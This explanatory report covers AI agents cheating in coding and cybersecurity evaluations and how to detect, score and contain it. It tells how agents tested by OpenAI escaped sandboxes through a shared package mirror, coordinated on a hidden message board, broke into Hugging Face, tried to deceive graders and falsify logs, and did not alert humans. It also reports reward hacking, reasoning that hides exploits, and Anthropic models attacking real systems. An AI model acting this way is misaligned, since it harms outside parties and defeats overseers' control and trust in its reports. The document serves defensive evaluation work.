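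In the first round, before any cheat appeared in the record, 133 of 408 team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. When Vaid removed it for team agents with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated.

Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take the acceptance as permission. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But the record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why so many copied a cheat marked as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the record also cheated. Evaluators therefore have to consider a shared record as another leak, even if it contains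 no answers.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate reached only 12%.

The habit didn't always carry over to new work. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But in the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

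*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) trained small open models until they reward-hacked, then showed those models' code to other models as reference material. After ten examples from one such model, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Most of the open models shown the examples stayed near zero, though some may have been unable to reproduce the hack. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the most susceptible models, whereas the only Claude model in Vaid's experiments never cheated.

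In both studies, the experimenters usually supplied the first cheat, so neither shows how often one would arise and spread in normal use. But they show that a test of isolated agents can miss most of the cheating the same models would do in a team.

### What each detection method misses

Reading transcripts can reveal almost any kind of cheating, including kinds nobody expected, and evaluators now mostly use models to do it. ImpossibleBench is an unusually clean test of how well this works because its tasks can only be passed by cheating. On the short LiveCodeBench problems, model reviewers caught 86–89% of the cheats. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. Some of the agents they missed had given plausible excuses. One had to make software prefer new setting names over outdated ones, but the altered test required the opposite. The agent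 followed the test and described this as backward compatibility, which the reviewer accepted.

Gabor and colleagues were more positive about model judges. On the sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But it had only one solution file to read for each problem. People also reviewed only the 27 submissions that looked suspicious, so the results would not include any hack that every method missed. Today's model judges are probably better than those in either study, but the agents whose work they check have improved too.

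Logs of file access don't depend on anyone's interpretation. Thaman's harness records every command, file read and file change, and fixed rules flag actions such as opening the grader's files. A check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms, in which an agent had listed a folder without using its contents. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but with a sample that small, the true share of unflagged runs with exploits could still be nearly 6%, about as high as the overall exploit rate. This method also misses exploits the rules don't cover, and it can't detect an agent that satisfies a weak test with code of its own.

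An agent that hard-codes the visible answers should fail held-out tests, which it cannot see. In EvilGenie, these tests worked less well than one might expect, singling out only two of the five clear hacks on problems that were themselves sound. Two other hacks failed even the visible tests, and in the fifth, the agent edited the test script but also wrote a correct solution. The held-out tests also flagged four honest solutions that missed an edge case or ran too slowly, while three incomplete solutions passed both sets of tests.

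The three missed hacks don't affect the benchmark score, because none turned a wrong solution into a pass, but missing them understates how often the model tries to cheat. Checking for changes to the test files, by contrast, flags harmless actions. Gemini deleted the test script on 3.4% of the sound problems after solving them correctly, apparently to tidy up.

Hu and colleagues ran each submission through two graders. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained one of three known exploits, passed a grader with the usual weaknesses and failed a stricter one. Meeting all three conditions is fairly reliable evidence that the exploit caused the pass. However, this method misses any other kind of exploit. Some of their models also hard-coded answers, which passed both graders and so weren't counted.

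Evaluators can measure the effect of cheating without identifying individual cases by comparing scores with a leak open and closed, as Cursor did. When another evaluator, Scale AI, blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST. This method measures only the effect of leaks that the evaluator has thought to close.

A pass on an impossible task reveals cheating without a reviewer, but only if the task really is impossible. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini checked their altered SWE-bench tests and had to discard 8.8% of those with one wrong value, because the original fix or an empty patch still passed. They could not run this check on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions. Because every task is artificial, the method also can't show whether a particular score on a real benchmark is genuine.

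Asking a model whether it cheated is easy but unreliable. In 2025, o3 readily said that its approach went against the user's intentions. The models in AISI's tests didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have thought it was allowed.

The reasoning that a model writes as it works also does not always explain or reveal an exploit. Thaman found no explicit rationale in 28% of exploits by models whose reasoning was available. In the other 72%, the rationale usually presented the shortcut as efficient. In two of the four models that Hu and colleagues trained, the reasoning hid or disguised nearly all of the hacks. AISI also saw the opposite, where a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

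These weaknesses differ enough that it makes sense to combine methods. File logging and held-out tests are easy to run on every attempt, and model reviewers can read the transcripts while people check what they flag. People should also read some of the unflagged passing attempts to find what the other methods miss.

### How to score a run that cheated

Once an evaluator finds that a model cheated, the score depends on how that run is counted. GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme example. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, METR's standard method, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than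 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

A simpler example shows what each choice assumes. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes 50 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. If *q* is the share of those 20 tasks that it could have solved honestly, it deserves a score of (50 + 20*q*) / 100.

| Treatment of the 20 runs | Score | Implied value of *q* |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% | 0 |
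| Exclude | 62.5% | 0.625, the rate on the other 80 tasks |
| Count as passes | 70% | 1 |
| Rerun with the leak closed | 50% + 20 points × *q* | Measured |

Excluding the runs assumes that the agent is as good at the tasks where it cheated as at the rest. If agents cheat mostly when a task is too hard for them, excluding those runs overstates their ability. Counting the runs as failures can understate it, as in Anthropic's BrowseComp reruns, where *q* was 8 out of 11, or about 0.73. With the same *q*, the score here would be about 65%.

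Undetected cheats affect all these figures. If the reviewers catch only 60% of cheats and found 20, there were probably about 33 in total. Roughly 13 of the 50 passes counted as honest would then also be cheats, leaving about 37 honest passes.

CAISI suggests discarding cheating runs by hand if they are rare, and having the scoring system mark them as failures if they are common. This is practical because excluding a few runs hardly changes a score, while excluding many can leave whole tasks without data. But a failure is fair only if the instructions prohibited the shortcut. If they didn't, as with the flags on Cybench, evaluators should close the leak, state the rule and run the task again. Rerunning the task with the leak still open is worse than not rerunning it, because the agent may cheat again in a way that the reviewers miss.

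How to count cheating also depends on what the score is for. A company that wants an agent to work unattended should count cheating as failure, since the agent didn't do the job. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous can't safely count it as failure, because a model that cheated might have been able to succeed honestly. METR had to rely on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models.

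A failed attempt to cheat need not lower a capability score. An agent that guesses a flag wrongly and then finds it legitimately has still solved the task. Evaluators should publish a separate count of failed attempts alongside the score, as well as the number of successful cheats and how they treated those cases.

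## What happened in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026?

In most cases so far, an agent that cheated spoiled a score and did little other harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, coordinated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents off the internet and apart from one another, but both restrictions depended on a single piece of software, which the agents used to install packages.

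### The benchmark

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives the agent a program with a known security flaw, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The flaws are real and come from ordinary applications, the Linux kernel, and Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8. The agent has to turn the flaw into an exploit, an attack that makes the target run code it shouldn't. To prove it succeeded, the agent submits a flag that the harness created and stored where only a successful attack should reach it.

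A correct flag isn't enough for a pass, because an agent may have got in through a different, easier flaw. A judge therefore also reads the transcript and decides whether the exploit used the intended flaw. In the benchmark designers' own tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes.

The designers also blocked internet access, partly to stop agents from looking up answers, but let agents install packages from a few approved sites. They didn't have a working exploit for every task, and they acknowledge that some flaws may be impossible to exploit. For example, a flaw might only let an attacker crash a program. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the designers estimate that 60–70% of the tasks are solvable when the targets' standard protections are switched off.

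### The package mirror

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection. An agent that needed a package requested it from a mirror, a server inside OpenAI's research environment that fetched packages from public registries and kept copies. The mirror ran on Artifactory, a program made by JFrog.

The mirror could contact the internet, so an agent that controlled what the mirror fetched could reach the internet through it. Agents in separate runs also used the same mirror, at first with the same login, so one agent could leave text there for others to read.

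According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents were already using the mirror in both ways by May. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it couldn't open. It tried to make the mirror fetch them and failed, but it left a file behind. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, which the shared login allowed them to do without a break-in. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the mirror to reach the internet, partly with information from the notes. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

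On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the mirror. A security alert the next day led staff to the evaluation, where they saw agents using the mirror to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use took the mirror down, and the staff who investigated discovered the administrator-level break-in.

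OpenAI rebuilt the mirror, blocked the routes the agents had used to take it over and removed the shared login. It restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board, although the staff who handled the June alert had already connected it to ExploitGym.

These repairs resembled the BenchJack patches that blocked one exploit but left the agent and the grader in the same environment. The rebuilt mirror still fetched files from the internet, and separate runs still shared it. Agents reached the internet again in the first minutes of 8 July, less than two days after the mirror came online.

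### The attack

After the restart, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets large enough to run for days. The most detailed account of what they did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a message in the mirror asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

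Besides trading tips, the agents coordinated their work. One with a large budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts so that the rest could learn from the results. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached.

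On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, an agent uploaded a dataset that made one of Hugging Face's servers reveal its credentials. The server was processing files from strangers while holding credentials for the production system, which is much the same fault as running a submission where the answer key is stored.

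Hundreds of agents then dropped their other projects to join the attack, and about 700 took part overall. By the afternoon they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. They eventually ran code on 41 of its data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took private data from CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company didn't yet know whose it was.

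OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own role three days later, while investigating an alert about agents that had broken into its infrastructure. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files those agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

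### Tasks that nobody had solved

In OpenAI's internal evaluations, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others.

Agents with impossible tasks kept looking for another way because they couldn't finish and stop, as agents with solvable tasks could. OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the board. Persistence helps a model with a hard task, but it also gave these agents more time to find a way around their tasks.

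A task that no model has solved isn't necessarily impossible, and some impossible tasks may be missing from OpenAI's list. The designers' estimate implies that around 270 to 360 tasks have no intended solution, well above the 198 on the list, possibly because OpenAI counted any correct flag as a solution. Agents may therefore have "solved" some impossible tasks by exploiting a different flaw.

Most benchmark designers can avoid this problem by running a reference solution for each task before anyone uses it. ExploitGym's designers couldn't do this for every task because working exploits are so hard to write. They could still give agents an official way to report that a task seems impossible. A similar option sharply reduced GPT-5's cheating in ImpossibleBench.

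### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". It said they had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions and had broken in to get them. Early commentary followed this account. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, wrote that the model broke in to cheat "by stealing the answers".

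METR found that the agents on the board already had a way to get the flags. Within an hour of the board's first message, one agent suggested that the harness computed each flag from details of the task and a default key. Another later confirmed this by comparing a computed flag with a real one. Agents could therefore compute the flag for any task without attacking the target. The evaluator could have prevented this by choosing a random key for each run and keeping it out of the agents' reach.

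The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to read their transcripts and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw, so they didn't simply submit the flags they had computed. An agent that had already seen its computed flag described itself as "poisoned", since it expected the judge to find the flag in its transcript. The agents therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and hoped records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face would help.

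OpenAI had never implemented that second check. According to METR, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they had computed on the first night.

METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Of these, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 sought solutions or records of other attempts. The main aim was learning about the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

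The two accounts are closer than they first seem, since most of these agents had both aims. The categories also overlap, because a record of someone else's attempt might reveal a solution, how the scorer works, or both. But METR's account better explains why agents would attack a company when they already had their flags and believed that no legitimate solution existed. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day as METR's, still says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", although it also describes their attempts to deceive the grader.

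Which remedy would have worked depends on the agents' motive. Keeping solutions off the internet would have removed much of the reason for the attack if the agents mainly wanted solutions. It would have made little difference if they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, because they would have been trying more to corrupt the verdict than to get the answers.

The missing check also matters in runs without attacks on anything outside the test, because counting flags alone would greatly inflate scores such as GPT-5.5's.

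The agents understood that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some held back from particular steps, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Such concerns rarely stopped an agent from taking part. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

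### How reliable METR's findings are

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more, so their figures for the size of the board are probably close.

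Their findings about motives are less certain. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the model's analysis but couldn't rule it out. The team also didn't have time to check the classification of the 100 agents in detail. Agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. METR found small-scale tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

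METR accepted no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

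The investigation did not cover the message boards in May, the later break-in at OpenAI, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or how training had produced the agents' behaviour. The main evidence on these subjects comes from OpenAI itself, which had the security company CrowdStrike validate key findings.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that some had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. But a flaw in the setup also let it write files into the environment where the library was stored. The agent used this access to copy the original library into its submission and received a positive reward, so training reinforced the behaviour.

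The designers meant the agent to see only the library's outputs, but they kept the library in an environment that the agent could change. They could have run the library in a separate environment that only accepted inputs and returned outputs. A grader that checked for copied code might also have withheld the reward.

Another agent had to set the time of a post on a test social media site to a particular value, but the site had no way to do this. The agent gained administrator rights on its machine, changed the time and was rewarded. The task was broken, as many of ExploitGym's were, and the grader checked only the result.

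OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run used to train the main research model, agents probed their surroundings increasingly often. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent, but serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. The research model had trained while the earlier message board was in use, so it may have learned that looking for other agents' messages was worthwhile.

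These trends don't show how much any one reward contributed to the attack, and OpenAI was also deliberately training the model to persist and collaborate. But they fit the controlled experiments in which models learned to cheat in faulty training environments and cheated far less once researchers repaired those environments.

### What failed and what OpenAI changed

The table lists the separations that failed and the changes OpenAI announced in response.

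| Separation | How it failed | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| Agents from the internet | The mirror could fetch outside material for them | Removal of Artifactory from the agents' research environment; no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk runs, which may use only a cached service |
| One run from another | Separate runs shared the mirror | Isolation, restriction or replacement of shared services; training to resist messages from unverified channels |
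| Sandbox from the surrounding systems | Agents took control of the machine around their container and later of other OpenAI systems | Sandboxes based on virtual machines, with independent network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster |
| Agents from the flags | Agents could compute the flags | No specific repair; OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running |
| Agents from the reward in training | Graders rewarded copied answers and tampering | Wider use of reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour; set thresholds for intervening in training |
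| Detection from the decision to continue | Staff saw warnings but let the June run continue and restarted evaluations in July | Automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions; round-the-clock alerts; a pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false |

The most important change may be the new rule that staff need a reason to let a run continue after a severe alert. In June, they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it.

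OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but detecting a known incident is easier than detecting a new one. The monitoring also relies partly on agents stating their intentions in their reasoning, which these agents did unusually openly.

OpenAI has announced no changes to address the missing judge or the impossible tasks. Anyone rerunning ExploitGym would need to deal with both, as well as the predictable flags.

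OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full ability. It had to disable the filters that block hacking requests, since they would have blocked the test. But instructions to stay within the permitted systems don't make a model worse at exploiting the assigned target. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its production software and instructions cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%.

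## What does a sandbox stop, and what does it leave open?

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents got out through the package mirror. A sandbox usually combines several restrictions, and an evaluator has to know what each one does and doesn't prevent.

### The usual restrictions

A container keeps the agent's files and processes apart from the rest of the machine. But all containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel must still break through the software that runs the virtual machine. Agent benchmarks often use Docker containers. Houlamy and colleagues point to a stronger alternative, Firecracker, which runs each workload in its own small virtual machine.

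| Restriction | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Reading or changing the host's files and processes | Bugs in the shared kernel; careless settings |
| Virtual machine | Most attacks through a shared kernel | Bugs in the virtual machine software; any service connected to it |
| Unprivileged user account | Reading or changing files reserved for other accounts | Files with loose permissions |
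| Read-only files | Editing the tests or scoring scripts | Reading them; replacing the tools they use |
| Tests copied in at grading time | Reading the tests while working | Changes the agent made to the container beforehand |
| Fresh environment for each run | Finding files from an earlier run | Leaks within a run; services that several runs share |
| Network allow-list | Connecting to unlisted sites | Everything the listed sites offer |

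Suppose an evaluator grades the ABS task in the agent's container, copying the tests in at the end and making them read-only. The agent can't read the tests while it works, and its code can't edit them later. But the tests use the Go tools installed in that container, which the agent may have replaced. Running the agent under an account that can't change those tools prevents this. Even then, the agent's interpreter runs inside the test program, so it could report a false pass.

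### Policies and mechanisms

A policy is a rule about what the agent may read, change or contact, and a mechanism is whatever enforces it. For example, a firewall that drops every connection is a mechanism that enforces the policy "no internet access". Terminal-Bench 3.0's instruction not to look for solutions online is a policy without a mechanism.

In Harbor, a task's author writes the network policy and the sandbox provider supplies the mechanism that enforces it. According to Harbor's *Network Policy*, the author can choose full access, no access or a list of permitted hosts, with different settings for the agent's work and for grading. The agent's setting doesn't apply while the harness installs the agent, so the harness can download a program such as Claude Code and then close every connection except the one to the model.

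Not every provider can enforce every network policy. Docker can't block the network for Windows containers, for example, and some providers can't change the policy once a sandbox is running. If a provider can't enforce the policy a task needs, Harbor rejects the run instead of continuing under a weaker one. Prime Intellect, whose software also runs Harbor tasks, listed no-network support as missing in July 2026. A network ban in a task file could therefore be enforced by one program but not by another.

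Providers also enforce the same list in different ways. Beam translates each host name into network addresses before it applies the rule, so it may also allow other sites at the same address. Vercel checks the name a program gives when it opens an encrypted connection. Harbor's lists contain hosts, not pages, so an author who wants the agent to read one manual on GitHub has to allow all of GitHub.

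### Where four frameworks grade

The table compares Harbor with Inspect AI (a general evaluation framework), the SWE-bench harness, and METR's Task Standard (a format for agent tasks). The Harbor entries are based on its documentation, and the rest are based on Houlamy and colleagues.

| Framework | Where the submission runs during grading | Where the scoring code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect AI | Usually the sandbox where the agent worked | Inspect's own process, outside the sandbox |
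| SWE-bench harness | A fresh container with the agent's patch | The harness, which reads the test log from that container |
| METR's Task Standard | The agent's container | The same container, under a different user account |
| Harbor, shared verifier | The agent's container | The same container |
| Harbor, separate verifier | A second container, which receives only declared files | That second container |

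Inspect's scorer is out of the agent's reach, which is enough if the agent only has to return a text answer. But a scorer that needs to test a program typically runs the test in the agent's sandbox, using whatever files and tools the agent left there, so its measurements may be unreliable even though the agent can't reach the scorer itself. The SWE-bench harness starts a fresh container to avoid any tools the agent replaced, but it still takes the verdict from a log that the patched code can write to. METR's arrangement depends on the agent never gaining administrator rights.

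When Harbor introduced its separate verifier, authors had to switch it on. Harbor's current page on environment variables labels the separate verifier the default, though Terminal-Bench 2.0 uses the shared container. The choice between the two affects the score file as well as the tests. Harbor's *Overview* specifies that the test script writes the score to a file in the environment where it runs, and in a shared container the agent has already worked alone in that environment.

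Shared containers also make it harder to protect passwords. Harbor can give the grader a password only while grading runs, but a program the agent left running in the same container might still be able to read it. Harbor advises authors to keep the sandbox provider's credentials out of the sandbox altogether.

### Two defences, separately and together

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured what happens when an evaluator protects the test data, the scoring code, both or neither. Their agents had to improve a machine learning model that predicts credit risk, classifies images or identifies the sentiment of sentences. Each workspace held the training script, the scoring script and the test data. The agent proposed changes to the files, and the harness applied them and ran the scripts.

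One defence blocked the training program from reading the test data. The other computed the score with an untouched copy of the scoring code from outside the workspace, so the agent's edits to its own copy did not affect the result. The experiment used a scripted attacker that always tried both ways of cheating, and ordinary agents that were asked only to improve the score.

| Defence | Scripted attacker: tampering succeeded | Scripted attacker: test data leaked | Ordinary agents: runs compromised |
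|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Untouched scoring code | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| No reads of test data | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results were the same for both language models, with 120 scripted runs and 240 ordinary runs per model under each condition. The scripted figures are all 0% or 100%, as expected, because the scripted attacker never varies. They confirm that each defence stops the kind of attack it targets but not the other.

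The 50% rate for ordinary agents is less informative. The models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, are small and old. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the scoring script as attempted tampering. The rate also combines two agent designs, so one may have edited the script every time and the other never.

The ordinary agents made no recorded attempt to read the test data, but the scripted attacker showed that it was still exposed, and a later model might look for it. An evaluator who had seen only the ordinary agents' runs might have missed this and decided that untouched scoring code was sufficient.

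Protecting the scoring code increased the median running time by about 25–31% with ordinary agents, while blocking reads of the test data added only a few percent. With a control agent that changed nothing, both defences together added about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and checks that an active agent triggers. None of the control agent's runs caused a false alarm.

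The monitor that enforces the read ban tracks file access from inside the running program, so it can miss reads by other programs that the script starts. Atinafu and Cohen acknowledge this and suggest having the operating system enforce the ban. Leaving the test data out of the agent's container would be simpler still. Because the monitor can miss reads, the count of zero attempts covers only those it could detect.

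### Six mechanisms compared

Zheng and colleagues compared a wider range of mechanisms, using 419 exploits from runs on Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench and ClawsBench. The exploits span 178 task packages, each made up of the files for one task. For each exploit, the researchers asked whether a given mechanism alone would have made it impossible.

They sorted the underlying weaknesses into seven dimensions. Four of these concern the separation between agent and grader:

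- The agent can see protected material, such as hidden tests.
- The agent can change files or programs that the grader trusts.
- Undeclared material reaches the grader along with the submission.
- The harness reads the score from a source that the agent controls.

For each weakness, the table shows how many of the affected packages each mechanism protected. A package counted as protected only if the mechanism stopped every exploit that used that weakness.

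| Mechanism, used alone | Packages protected |
|---|---|
| Separate verifier | 82–95% on each of the four dimensions above |
| Hiding the grader's files until grading | Nearly as many as the separate verifier for visible material |
| Unprivileged user account | About half for visible material and for trusted files |
| Read-only task files | About a third for trusted files |
| Limits on privileges and on requests to the kernel | 2% |
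| Network block | 2% |

Hiding the grader's files keeps secrets almost as well as a separate verifier does, because most of the leaks were files sitting in the agent's environment. But it can't stop undeclared material from reaching the grader or ensure that the score comes from a trustworthy source. The separate verifier was the only one of the six mechanisms that removed those kinds of exploits.

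Starting each run in a fresh environment removed none of the exploits in this collection, presumably because each took place within a single run. It wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from exchanging messages between runs either, since they left those messages in the mirror, outside their containers.

None of the mechanisms helped with graders that fail open or with tests that don't capture the intended task. Both faults are in how the grader interprets a result, so moving the grader elsewhere doesn't fix them. This limits what the 82–95% means in practice, because a package can be protected on all four dimensions and still have weak tests. Weak tests accounted for most of the successful hacks in Terminal Wrench.

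The figures also cover only known exploits. An agent that finds one exploit blocked may look for another, as BenchJack did after each round of patches, so the share of runs with cheating could fall by less than these percentages suggest. The figures are better evidence of which mechanism to install first, and that result is clear, at least for evaluators whose tasks resemble these.

### When a network block matters more

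The network block removed only 2% because most exploits in the collection used files already on the agent's machine. Benchmarks built from public repositories are different because their answers can be online. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had copied the fixes for SWE-bench Pro's bugs from the web in more than half of its attempts. A separate verifier would have stopped none of those attempts, because the agent submitted a working fix in the normal way.

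Zheng and colleagues report a case of the same problem in a Terminal-Bench 3 task, which asks the agent to work out which records in a telecom company's data belong to the same customer. In one run, the agent found the public repository that the task came from, downloaded the hidden labels and converted them into the required format. The submission passed all ten of the verifier's tests, even though the verifier was in a separate environment. In another run, an agent worked out the groups from the records and received the same score. For a task like this, the evaluator needs to block the agent's network access as well as separate the grader.

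### Permitted services, kernel bugs and broken tasks

An allow-list controls which services an agent can contact, but not what it does with them, as the misuse of OpenAI's package mirror showed. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the connection to the model's provider carries a similar risk. Nearly every agent needs that connection, but the provider may also offer file storage and web search over it, so an agent could search the web without contacting a website directly. The evaluator can reduce the risk by forwarding only requests to the model and keeping the provider's password outside the sandbox.

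The isolation itself can also fail. Houlamy and colleagues assume that containers and virtual machines enforce their configured boundaries, although they note that agents have escaped containers and found new bugs in virtual machines. Their assumption is reasonable for a task like ABS. It is much weaker in a cybersecurity test, where the evaluator chooses a model for its skill at finding such bugs and often turns off its safeguards. Anthropic was already using its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes before its own incidents. Afterwards, it moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and did more of this sandbox testing with unreleased models.

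Restrictions can also make a task impossible to grade. Bercovich designed a task in which the agent installs Windows XP in a virtual machine and leaves it running at the login screen. The grader searches the virtual disk for 12 Windows files, takes a screenshot of the machine and compares it with reference images. A separate verifier in Harbor could check the disk but not the screen, because it receives only copied files, not running processes.

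The harness would have to take the screenshot before the agent's container stops, and an agent in control of that container might be able to fake the screenshot. Faking is easier to prevent if the evidence is in a separate service, such as a database that the agent had to update. Harbor can stop the agent's container and then collect the data from the database's container, which the agent can no longer affect.

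Limits on memory or processing power can change what a task measures. Bercovich warns that when resources are tight, a task may pass on one setup and fail on an almost identical one. He also considers it unfair to impose such limits without telling the agent. An evaluator can catch many of these problems by running the reference solution under the same restrictions as the agent. But restrictions don't have to make tasks harder. In Thaman's experiments, a hardened environment prevented most exploits and barely changed the success rate.

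### A boundary that nobody checked

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 runs. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth, which the first search missed because it had left out a set of transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

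Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests, had supplied the environments. In each test, the model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target, and the prompt said that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were in fact connected to the internet, and neither company noticed. Over seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, four models broke into real systems:

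- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. This happened in four runs.
- An internal research model couldn't reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. It stopped when it realised that the system was real.
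- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abort its task.

OpenAI's agents had to exploit a flaw to reach the internet, whereas Anthropic's faced no barrier. Both companies believed in a policy of "no internet access", but no working mechanism enforced it. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

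Anthropic says checking every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. One simple check is to run a script inside the sandbox that tries to contact several outside addresses, and to cancel the evaluation if any attempt succeeds. The script should try every available route, including proxies and package servers. It should run before each evaluation because a later change can reopen a connection.

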